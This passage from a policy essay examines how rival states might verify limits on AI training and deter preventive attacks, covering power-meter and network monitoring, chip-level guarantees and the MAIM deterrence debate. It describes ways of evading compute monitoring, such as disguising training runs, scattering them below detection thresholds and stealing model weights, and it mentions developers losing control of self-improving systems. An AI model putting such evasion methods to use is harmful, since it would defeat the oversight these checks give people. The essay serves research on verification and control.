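| Today | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| In two years, halving every 14 months | 9 days | 88 days | 2.4 years |
| In two years, halving every 8 months | 4 days | 36 days | 1 year |
| In two years, halving every 5 months | 1 day | 10 days | 104 days |

At the middle rate, B could finish on 10,000 chips in 36 days, before A had clarified the first alarm. Faster chips would shorten these times.

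The rates are uncertain for reasons that the confidence interval doesn't cover. The data end in 2023 and measure how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to military value. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the gains to a change of design that helps large training runs much more than small ones. If this is right, a small secret programme would benefit less than the table suggests. But nobody has shown that the decline has stopped, so the parties would probably have to lower the limit from time to time.

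A lower limit on training compute would bring many more sites under inspection. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would prohibit training above a set limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A site with 1,000 chips could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. By their figures, between 1,300 and 30,000 data centres have at least that many chips. The proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand, which shows how far researchers are from agreeing on an AI equivalent of the IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium.

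### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the most detailed account of how inspection might work. They drew on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts, and considered only activities that use thousands of chips for several months. A verifier would have to establish four things:

- The developer produced its declared models, and their outputs, in the way it says it did.
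- Those models have the properties that the agreement requires, such as passing a safety test.
- Known data centres have done no undeclared work.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could break the rules.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways of checking, which they call layers.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | How ready it is |
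|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | The chip keeps a record of its work for confidential analysis | The other side may distrust whoever made the chip | Some versions are in commercial use, but not secure enough against a state |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment around the chips | Needs development |
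| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much work the chips did, and inspectors rerun samples | Needs a separate computing site that both sides trust | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully | Could start soon |
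| National intelligence | Each state uses its own agents and technical collection | Third parties can't easily check the findings | Already in use |

The operator declares what its chips have been doing. Inspectors rerun some of that work to see whether it gives the declared results, and use the meters to check whether the declared work adds up to the total. In a year, 100,000 chips running continuously would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so a forbidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 8 percent of the data centre's time. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 92 percent of that time. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to account for more than 99.9 percent, which seems far beyond anything a power meter could support.

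Several mediocre layers of verification can be effective together. If three independent layers each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation in time, the chance that at least one would succeed is 87.5 percent. That is just above the 86 percent that A needed in the illustrative model when *r* was 0.7. But if two layers always failed together, the chance would fall to 75 percent. For example, a small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews, and a flaw in a trusted computing site could undermine both taps and sensors. Taps and sensors also work only where inspectors have installed them, so finding hidden sites would depend heavily on intelligence agencies, insiders and records of chip sales.

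Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. But they expect that without much more research and testing, a determined state could get round the three technical layers.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they say that most of the technical methods need years of work, but that governments needing an agreement sooner could often rely on physical access instead. Using existing technology, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings, because chips come from few factories.

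Inspectors who count chips learn where they are but not what they are doing. One remedy Scher and Thiergart propose is to restrict the cables connecting the chips. Inspectors might allow 128 chips to exchange data quickly among themselves but only very slowly with anything outside the group. The outside connection would be fast enough to send users written answers but too slow for the group to contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors could check the connections without seeing any code. The restriction would also make the chips less useful to their owner, which makes it harder to meet the condition that a country loses less by accepting limits than by racing.

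If other measures fail, the parties can switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the most reliable fallback, since inspectors can confirm that a data centre is idle without learning anything about its owner's models. It is also the most disruptive, because the same chips may be serving hospitals and banks.

### What have researchers tested?

Some technical layers of verification have moved from proposals to early experiments. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of the power used by a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A program trained on these recordings could tell with 97 percent accuracy whether the chip was training a model, running one for ordinary use or doing non-AI work, even for models that were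 not in the program's training data.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as ordinary use. For three of them, an improved detector still caught training at least 99 percent of the time, although it had not seen the disguise being tested before. The fourth result matters more to inspectors, because a state would choose whichever disguise worked best. Inspectors would also have to combine many readings before raising an alarm, since an error rate of 3 percent on 100,000 chips would give 3,000 wrong readings in every round.

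*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports a more basic limitation. A power meter can show that chips are behaving as they would during training, but not that a model is learning. The paper's tests included five kinds of work that use power in the same rhythm as training but don't train a model, and every detection rule classified all five as training in at least 97 percent of recordings. Inspectors should respond to an alarm by asking questions or rerunning a sample of the work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) covers the related task of checking an operator's declaration against the current that an H200 chip draws.

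Another proposal is to monitor the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of everything that enters or leaves. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the data, but any change to the data would produce a different fingerprint. The inspectors keep the fingerprints and later choose some at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure site for checking. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive.

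Inspectors can check records efficiently by choosing them at random. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, checking 3,200 gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. If 8 percent are false, checking 39 gives the same chance.

The design doesn't require both sides to trust the same processor, a requirement that was also a central difficulty with the sealed boxes for checking nuclear warheads. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but so far the device is only a design. It would not stop B from doing forbidden work inside the data centre, but it would make it hard for B to get the results out through the monitored cables. Somebody would still have to watch the building for other ways of getting them out.

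### Should the chip report violations or prevent them?

A more ambitious idea is to attach a monitoring device to every chip. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. The technical volume of their later study, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), describes the two main parts: a "guarantee processor" that monitors the AI chip, and a secure enclosure that protects both the processor and the chip. If anyone tries to break in, the device disables itself. Manufacturers could build these parts into new chips or add them to existing ones. One use would be to count the operations that many chips perform together, as a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP requires.

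*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, a processor provides evidence of what an AI chip has done, and governments decide how to respond. In a ruleset-based agreement, the processor also blocks work that breaks the agreed rules.

Verification alone gives A warning, which helps only if A has time to respond and is willing to do so. An enforced rule stops the violation and lowers *r*. It also eases the commitment problem, because the hardware restricts what B can do later, at least until B finds a way round the device or builds chips without one. For example, if the chips needed fresh permission every month, they might soon stop working after B withdrew from the agreement, whereas B could leave a verification-based agreement with all of its chips in working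 order.

The same feature could frighten B, because in a crisis A might refuse to renew the permission and so disable B's computing, including the computing that runs its economy. A state that feared this would want its own uncontrolled chips in reserve and would have a reason to hide them. Aarne and Petrie consider several safeguards, including requiring several parties to approve new rules and keeping a baseline set of rules in force if they cannot agree. Two suspicious powers would probably find it easier to start with verification and add enforced limits only for the largest training runs.

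Both kinds of agreement depend on hardware that each side has reason to distrust. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied the allegation. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each design and make a guarantee processor and put both processors in every device. The device would lock if the two processors' outputs did not match. The blocs would still need an enclosure they both trusted, perhaps one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

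Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose detailed tests on about one finished device in a thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. The chance would be nearly 100 percent for 10,000 devices and less than 10 percent for 100. Such sampling is therefore much better at preventing a large secret training run than small violations.

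No such system is ready. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) finds that most hardware does not yet support full governance through the chip, although current chips can already help protect a model's weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the field as a whole, and warns that chip production may not stay as concentrated as it is now. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one version of flexHEG could probably be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing chips.

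### What would a training limit miss?

A state could keep to a limit on training and still become much more dangerous by running more copies of the models it already has, giving them better tools or training them further for a particular task. These activities can need far less compute than training a large model from scratch. Aarne and Petrie point out that breaking a rule on later training or use might take only a few compromised chips, and that getting a model out of the monitored system might take just one. Inspectors would find it very hard to detect violations this small.

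B might also steal the weights of A's best model instead of training its own. Inspectors could then account for every chip in B's declared data centres and still give A false reassurance. In September 2024 Belfield reported that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, the American research organisation. At that level a company could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not a leading intelligence service. An agreement would therefore need rules on protecting weights as well as on training. Nobody can control models that developers have already published.

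A large training run may not need a large building if its chips are spread across many sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each have as many chips as the 100,000-chip data centre in the example. If the longer distances halved their efficiency, they would need about 58 days for 10²⁶ FLOP. Each site would use less than the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

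Private companies own most of what inspectors would want to see in the United States. If Washington signed an agreement, it would have to make those companies admit foreign inspectors to sites that hold their most valuable secrets and their customers' data. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and commercial obstacles out of their analysis, but say these may cause problems before the technical ones do. The chemical industry accepted inspection once governments had agreed on managed access, but AI companies would be risking more, because an inspector could take a company's entire product by copying one file.

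### Is AI in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe think better instruments cannot solve these problems. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they put all of AI, not just its military uses, in their "dead zone" of widely used technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. To tell what an AI model is for, inspectors would probably need its algorithms, its training data and details of how the state uses it, which could expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore call proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed.

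One proposal is a cartel of leading states and companies whose members would make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. Weapons might have to use special chips, run on isolated networks or carry a digital watermark. Members would sell military AI only to buyers that accepted the same standards, much as nuclear suppliers require inspections of their customers. Companies might join to sell to governments or to avoid being shut out of markets. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated trade could have cost them up to $600 million a year.

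The cartel would help governments see how far their rivals were putting AI into weapons, but it would do much less about a civilian model capable enough to be dangerous in itself. Vaynman and Volpe's plan also requires that no state can keep a secret lead for long and that the first to reach AGI doesn't gain a massive advantage over the others. The cartel may be a sensible way to manage gradual competition, but it doesn't cover the case in which the temptation to attack is strongest, when a government thinks its rival is two years from a decisive weapon.

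Katzke and Futerman use the same theory to reach a more hopeful conclusion about that case. They agree that states probably can't control AI in general, but they argue that a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres, which would set it apart from most civilian AI. It would also play no part in the economy until it was finished, so inspectors could learn about the project without learning much else. States could help by keeping military AI out of the data centres where they train their largest models.

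They add that verification need not be very good, because both sides would be much better off if both held back. In their numerical example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it is more than 11 percent sure that its rival will. This result depends heavily on the payoff for holding back while the rival races, which is only 1 point lower here than the payoff when both race. If falling behind a superintelligent rival were worth −90 instead of 0, a state would have to be 92 percent sure.

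Vaynman and Volpe are discussing AI as a whole, while Katzke and Futerman are discussing one enormous project, so their claims are partly about different things and both could be right. But companies already use very large data centres to train general-purpose models for sale, and a superintelligence project might look just like the next commercial model from outside, and perhaps from inside.

An agreement could avoid the problem by banning every training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan took the same approach to enrichment plants. Inspectors would then only have to measure the size of a run, which is what they are best equipped to do. The ban would hurt companies, because it would also cover harmless products. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if training spread across many sites worked well or if better algorithms greatly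 reduced the compute required. Their argument is therefore strongest while the most dangerous models still need the largest data centres, and an agreement reached later would be harder to enforce.

### Could rivals share an agency or a laboratory?

Belfield thinks an international agency could work if it grew in stages. His International AI Agency would begin with the safety institutes that several governments have set up to test models, and move on to common standards, data-centre audits and inspections. Like the IAEA, it would promote peaceful uses as well as monitor compliance. Under a supporting Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, states could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules for AI.

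This gives China much less reason to join than it gives many other countries. The United States already restricts China's chip imports, and China is building up its own chip industry, so it might regard certification as a foreign veto over its development. Belfield also expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades to build. If the compute needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, a compute limit set today would have to fall about 180-fold over five years to cover the same abilities.

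Belfield's most ambitious proposal is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train the most advanced models together. This might be safer than a race among companies, but a rival outside the project would face a single, better-funded leader and might see an attempt to secure a monopoly on AGI. In the illustrative model, this could raise both *r* and *L* for China. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the final phase, after the project has absorbed the other projects, and by then an excluded power might think it had waited too long.

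Other writers propose including China from the start, either in a single international project or in a worldwide ban on superintelligence. A shared project would in principle leave neither side with a secret programme to fear, but it would make spying much easier for every participant. The Manhattan Project admitted only trusted allies, yet Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. An AI project would be easier to steal from, because a thief who got the model's weights would have the finished product. Spreading the sites among several countries, as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan proposed for uranium plants, would not help much, because a government that seized any site holding the weights could take the whole model and continue alone.

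Leaks would have some benefit for peace, because if B learned enough to keep up with A, neither would face the sudden shift in power that makes preventive attack tempting. But A would give up its lead, so it would probably prefer to race unless it was very afraid of the race itself.

Espionage is a weaker objection to an inspection agency than to a shared laboratory. Inspectors who count chips and check the size of training runs do not need to see the algorithms or the weights. If they also had to test a model for dangerous abilities, they could do it inside sealed computing equipment that runs only code both sides have approved. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions of this soon, but doubt that existing chips could keep out a well-resourced state.

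## Could deterrence remove the incentive to attack without trust?

Thorough inspection of AI programmes would take years of preparation and much cooperation. Some strategists think the United States and China could restrain each other sooner, and without trust, if each could make the other's bid for dominance fail. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

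### How would MAIM work?

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the case for deterrence in reply to critics. They argue that if only one state had superintelligence, its AI scientists and engineers could design new weapons faster than any rival could counter them, and might find a way around nuclear deterrence. An American promise to use such a system peacefully would do little to reassure Russia, for example.

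In their view, the most likely route to this position is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors. A lead of a few months could then become a huge one. The developer might also lose control of what it was building, which would endanger its allies as much as its enemies.

Rivals would therefore want to stop a recursion, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they could. The data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Protecting all three would slow a developer down.

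Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a state bidding for AI dominance should expect sabotage, ranging from covert interference with a training run to physical attacks on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. MAIM instead deters bids for dominance, because a rival could wreck the attempt. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short public version of the argument, predicts that MAIM will become the default.

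In the illustrative model, MAIM works by lowering *r*, since B doesn't try for dominance if it expects to fail. But B expects to fail only if A has a good chance of warning (a high *w*), can do real damage (a high *d*) and can bear the consequences of acting (*C*). B's programme therefore has to stay visible and easy to damage. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the 1972 treaty on missile defences, in which the superpowers agreed to remain vulnerable to each other's missiles.

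They don't think the arrangement would be safe if governments left it alone, so they ask for several stabilising measures:

- Rivals should agree on a ladder of responses, so that an early act of sabotage does not look like the start of a war.
- They should build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people.
- They should make data centres transparent enough for a rival to tell a dangerous project from one that runs consumer services. AI systems might eventually help with the inspections.
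- They could fit joint off-switches, which would let a rival stop a project without attacking it.

The simplest version of deterrence needs no treaty, but the more stable versions need much the same verification as an arms-control agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja expect fear of sabotage to give governments a reason to build that verification.

### Can each side see enough?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that either government could watch the other well enough.

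- Chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable signs of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model it had built for much less than comparable American ones, partly through better algorithms.
- A breakthrough may come too fast for intelligence agencies to recognise it.
- The work takes place in many laboratories, some with several sites. In 2025 American laboratories were probably easier for China to penetrate than Chinese ones were for the United States.
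- The spying that reveals a rival's progress can also steal its secrets, so the victim can't tell whether the spy wants to keep the balance or to win.

Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. If A misses a real bid for dominance, it may not get another chance to stop it. If A mistakes a national cloud-computing project for a bid, it may sabotage a harmless programme and start a conflict. Suppose each government reviews the other's programme once a month, with a 1 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a bid has begun. Over five years they would make 120 judgements between them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 70 percent.

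Each side also knows that the other may make this mistake. Arnold describes a spiral in which A reasons that it should attack first because B will attack if it thinks A is close. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) warns of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" for the same reason.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely but blame the race to superintelligence, which they say would create these fears with or without MAIM. They have a point, since governments considered attacking rivals' weapons programmes long before anyone proposed MAIM. But a doctrine can still make the fear worse. If A announces that it will sabotage any dangerous project and prepares to do so, B has more reason to expect an attack than if A had only worried in private.

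Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with critics about how quickly a recursion could produce superintelligence. David Abecassis argues that it could take days or weeks, and they reply that most projections put it at months to years. In the earlier example of monthly inspections, A needed up to three months to detect and clarify a violation. If a recursion took six months, A would have about three months left to act, but a recursion lasting three weeks could be over before the next inspection.

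### Where is the red line?

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that *Superintelligence Strategy* does not precisely define which projects should trigger sabotage. Hendrycks later gave the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. This is a clearer threshold than "AGI", but a company might automate a tenth of its research, then half, then nearly all of it, and A would have to decide when the remaining human involvement no longer mattered.

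Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise threshold for a response. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, adds in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that an explicit threshold lets an opponent safely do anything short of it.

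The comparison with the power grid is imperfect, because a state that causes a national blackout knows it has attacked someone, while a company that automates its research in small steps may think of each one as ordinary business. Its government may not know which steps would alarm a rival. A vague line is therefore riskier here, because B could cross it without meaning to.

### Would B believe the threat?

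In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable and find that MAIM lacks, or may lack, most of them. The table gives some of their objections beside replies from Hendrycks and Khoja.

| What nuclear deterrence had | Wildeford and Delaney on MAIM | Hendrycks and Khoja in reply |
|---|---|---|
| An unmistakable act to respond to | AI advances by small steps | Automated AI research is a usable line, and talks can refine it |
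| An attack that both sides can see coming | A state might hide or scatter its project | Frontier projects still need very large data centres |
| A known attacker | Nobody may be able to tell who used an AI system to attack | Sabotage deters whether or not the victim can name the saboteur |
| Retaliation that is almost sure to succeed | Sabotage may fail, and the victim can rebuild | MAIM disrupts a project and does not depend on retaliation |
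| A shared understanding of the rules | Most governments see training a model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous | Norms will change as officials grasp the danger |

The reply about retaliation is partly right, because A doesn't have to punish B if it can stop the project. But A must then be able to stop it, and B must believe that A would dare to try. Wildeford and Delaney note that an American nuclear policy document of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. In the illustrative model, an attack averts a loss of 60 for A. If B can make A lose more than that for attacking, A will not carry out its threat, even when it is certain that B is about to succeed.

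Rehman and colleagues raise a different problem. B loses its programme whether it halts out of fear or A sabotages it, so it has little to lose by carrying on. Iklé saw the same weakness in responses that merely restore the earlier balance. Suppose success is worth 100 to B, the project costs 10, and B loses nothing else if it fails. B will go ahead unless it thinks sabotage has more than a 90 percent chance of success. If the chance is only 60 percent, A would have to add a penalty worth more than 50 to deter B.

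Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a rival determined to race. A might push B towards slower and less dangerous methods by tying its threats specifically to recursion. B would also have to divert money from research to protection. If B hardened its sites while refusing to negotiate, A would have "ample confirmation" of B's belligerent intentions.

Hardening is weak evidence of bad intentions. B would also harden its sites if it wanted only to avoid sabotage, and it might refuse talks that seemed likely to reveal targets. Treating these actions as proof of bad intentions would repeat the central mistake of the security dilemma.

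### Does MAIM remove the incentive to attack or rely on it?

Michael Mazarr, another of MAIM's critics at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, but under MAIM each side enforces the rule by striking first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the structures differ. They describe MAIM as "preemption" and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, though an attack on unfinished AI would normally be called preventive. They also reject the criticism that threatening sabotage is coercive, arguing that the coercion comes from the state seeking total dominance and that its rival is acting in self-defence.

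The threat deters only if A would rather attack than let B succeed, whoever is morally right. MAIM can remove the incentive to attack early, because A can wait if it trusts that it will have warning and can still act later, but it must preserve the incentive to attack a project that crosses the line. If B believes the threat, A may never attack, but as in Debs and Monteiro's theory, this depends on A being able to see what B is doing.

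The Iranian comparison is discouraging. After the 2025 bombing, inspectors lost sight of the uranium, and a second round of attacks followed within a year. An AI developer could likewise respond to sabotage by moving its model and best researchers somewhere A could not see. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

MAIM also requires B to trust that A will leave B's programme alone as long as it stays below the line. Otherwise, B gains nothing by complying. That is hard to believe if A is running a similar project, because the tools A would use to stop B's bid could also clear the way for its own. It is even harder to believe if A already has AGI, the case in which Burdette and Demelash think an attack is more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a third state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leaders'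 projects or stealing their models.

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, distinguishes a strike that a state launches because it fears a rival from a coalition's threat against violations of agreed standards. He suggests that the second approach would make force less arbitrary. He would begin with measures such as withholding chips and reserve military action for extreme cases. An agreed standard would reduce the danger that B crosses a line by accident, and milder penalties would give B something to lose before anyone considered an attack. But the parties would first have to negotiate and verify the standard, so this version of deterrence could not replace an agreement.

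### Would a rival's lead be decisive?

All this assumes that A would suffer terribly if B got ahead. Fearon, whose earlier work explains the commitment problem, disputes that assumption in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that the main effect of nuclear weapons is to let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army, and that AGI is unlikely to undo this. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it very hard to invade.

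A state with AGI would need a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence to escape this vulnerability. In a first strike, it would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. The operation would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse the whole of it. If it needed 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, the chance of them all working would be about 37 percent. The defender could make the task harder with decoys, random movements and systems cut off from outside networks.

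Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely, because attackers can change the paths of their missiles, send decoys or deliver warheads by other means. Great economic growth would not help much either, since a richer state would still lose its cities in a nuclear war.

In the illustrative model, secure nuclear forces reduce *L*. If A would lose 30 instead of 100 by falling behind, it would do better to wait even at *r* = 0.7 and with no chance of warning, because it would lose 23.4 on average by attacking and 21 by waiting. Such forces also let B raise *C* by threatening retaliation, and neither effect requires inspectors to enter a data centre.

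Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might defeat nuclear deterrence altogether, and say that states cannot base their security on the hope that automated research will achieve little. Fearon answers that if we may imagine any ability the laws of physics allow, the only sensible policy is to try to destroy all AI research at once. He therefore starts with what even a very capable system would struggle to do, such as predicting a coin toss that decides where an enemy will attack. This seems a sounder way to plan, though it can't rule out an invention that nobody has thought of.

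His argument also leaves some dangers in place. He concedes that AGI could help a state seize marginal territory, and that a better chance of a successful first strike could frighten governments in a crisis and lead to new arms races. He expects states to restore their ability to retaliate, but this could take time. He offers no considered view on AI that acts on its own. If A fears that B will lose control of its system, A's ability to destroy B's cities in reply gives it little protection.

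Mueller also notes in his chapter that leaders act on what they expect AGI to do, and they may be wrong. A government that believes *L* is 100 will need an 86 percent chance of warning at *r* = 0.7, even if the true value is 30. Mueller therefore advises the leading state not to exaggerate the military value of AGI while its rival is nervous. He adds that Washington would find this hard, because AI companies have a louder voice and good commercial reasons to promise dramatic results.

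Expectations could also favour peace. Mueller suggests that China might be content to follow closely behind the United States and use AI more effectively, in which case it would gain more from spying than from sabotage. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition with no imminent defeat.

### Denial, punishment and reassurance

Mueller sorts the ways of discouraging a preventive attack into three approaches, which correspond to three quantities in the model.

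Denial lowers *d*. The state under threat defends or hides its facilities, makes them harder to damage, or builds enough spare capacity to recover. It pays for most of this in advance, and an attacker can then target whichever weak point remains. Denial also works badly against attacks that cost the attacker little. A covert operation that costs A only 3 is worth trying at *r* = 0.35 with no chance of warning, even if it averts only 10 percent of the loss.

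Punishment raises *C*. The United States and China already have forces that could answer a large, open attack, so this may require little more from them. A small or deniable attack is harder to deter, because a nuclear reply would seem out of proportion and the victim might not know whom to punish. The threat of losing its own AI programme in return may not be enough to deter a state that is losing the race, because it might willingly sacrifice that programme to cripple the leader's.

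Reassurance lowers *r* by making the future look tolerable without an attack. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war partly because it found the alternative intolerable. To reassure each other, two rivals might exchange technology, let each other see their programmes or deliberately leave some facilities exposed. But reputations change slowly, and either side can withdraw a benefit later. Rewards therefore work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well.

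RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy, by Frelinger and Mueller, combines a more resilient AI industry with countermeasures against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. A resilient industry lowers *d* for a rival thinking of attacking the United States. Countermeasures lower *L* for the United States, so it would have less reason to attack anyone. The strategy is meant to keep the United States' long-term options open, not to win the race or slow it down.

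MAIM requires A to recognise a decisive project and stop it in time, whereas Rideout requires A to survive if the project succeeds. Rideout therefore depends less on perfect intelligence. Its main weakness is that planners would have to prepare countermeasures to weapons that nobody can yet describe, and if superintelligence gave its owner total dominance, A might have no way to survive.

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", also puts resilience first. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, which might lower *r*. Each would improve its intelligence on the other (*w*), avoid falling far behind in AI (*L*), and protect its industry and society (*d* and *L*). RAND makes the related suggestion, in a 2026 paper on AI competition, that if damaging AI incidents become common, a country that handles them well may gain a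 strategic advantage.

Mazarr's plan depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many uneven steps, since scientific ideas will still need testing and new weapons will still need factories. He concedes that his assessment could change if one side faced a single, profound threshold.

### Hiding from attack also means hiding from inspectors

Some of these strategies would undermine inspection. The table shows how each affects the decision to attack and where it would meet the inspectors.

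| Strategy | Effect in the model | Relation to inspection |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Lowers *r*, but needs a high *w* and *d* and a bearable *C* | Relies on openness, which also shows where to strike |
| Denial | Lowers *d* | Hiding lowers *w*, but hardening a declared site need not |
| Punishment | Raises *C* | Little conflict |
| Reassurance | Lowers *r* | Openness raises *w* but may raise *d* |
| AGI Rideout | Lowers a rival's *d* and the adopting state's own *L* | Conflicts if resilience depends on secrecy |
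| Secure nuclear forces | Lower *L* and raise *C* | Little conflict, since submarines can hide while data centres stay open |

MAIM and denial conflict, because Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's projects to remain exposed, while Mueller, Mazarr and Frelinger want to make them harder to destroy. Wildeford and Delaney mention a tougher American alternative to MAIM, which would combine hardened sites with secrecy about progress and a promise of massive retaliation. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

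Whether denial makes an attack less likely depends on how a state pursues denial. Suppose that *r* is 0.7, A has a 90 percent chance of warning, and an attack would avert 60 percent of the loss but add a loss of 15 of its own. A narrowly prefers to wait. B then makes its programme harder to damage, so that an attack would avert only 40 percent. The table shows A's expected losses once B has finished this work.

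| | Attack now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Before B acts | 43 | 41.7 |
| B hardens declared sites (chance of warning stays at 90 percent) | 57 | 54.3 |
| B hides and scatters its sites (chance of warning falls to 50 percent) | 57 | 61.3 |

B's sites are equally hard to damage whether B hides them or hardens them in the open, but hiding them makes A prefer to attack. Open hardening keeps A waiting, although it leaves A worse off than before and may lead A to put more effort into its own race. At *r* = 0.35, A would wait even if B hid everything, as long as its suspicion did not rise, but the secrecy would probably make A more suspicious.

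A state that wants both resilience and inspection should therefore prefer protection that inspectors can see. It could reinforce buildings and power supplies, improve its ability to identify saboteurs, and keep spare data centres on the declared list. A could then locate and hit the spare data centres, but it would have to hit many more places to stop the programme.

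## How can states that distrust each other begin?

Inspections and limits suit governments that prefer mutual restraint to winning an arms race. If a government would race even if it were certain its rival had stopped, goodwill would not change its behaviour, and only a good chance of being caught would deter it. The first step towards an agreement is therefore to work out what each side wants.

### Do both sides want restraint?

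Two rivals may race for either of two reasons. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each races only because it fears that the other will.

The RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows that the race to AGI could be of either kind. In its model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or a faster one with less attention to safety. One of them will build AGI first and get the larger prize. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, which represents dangers such as losing control of the system or going to war over it.

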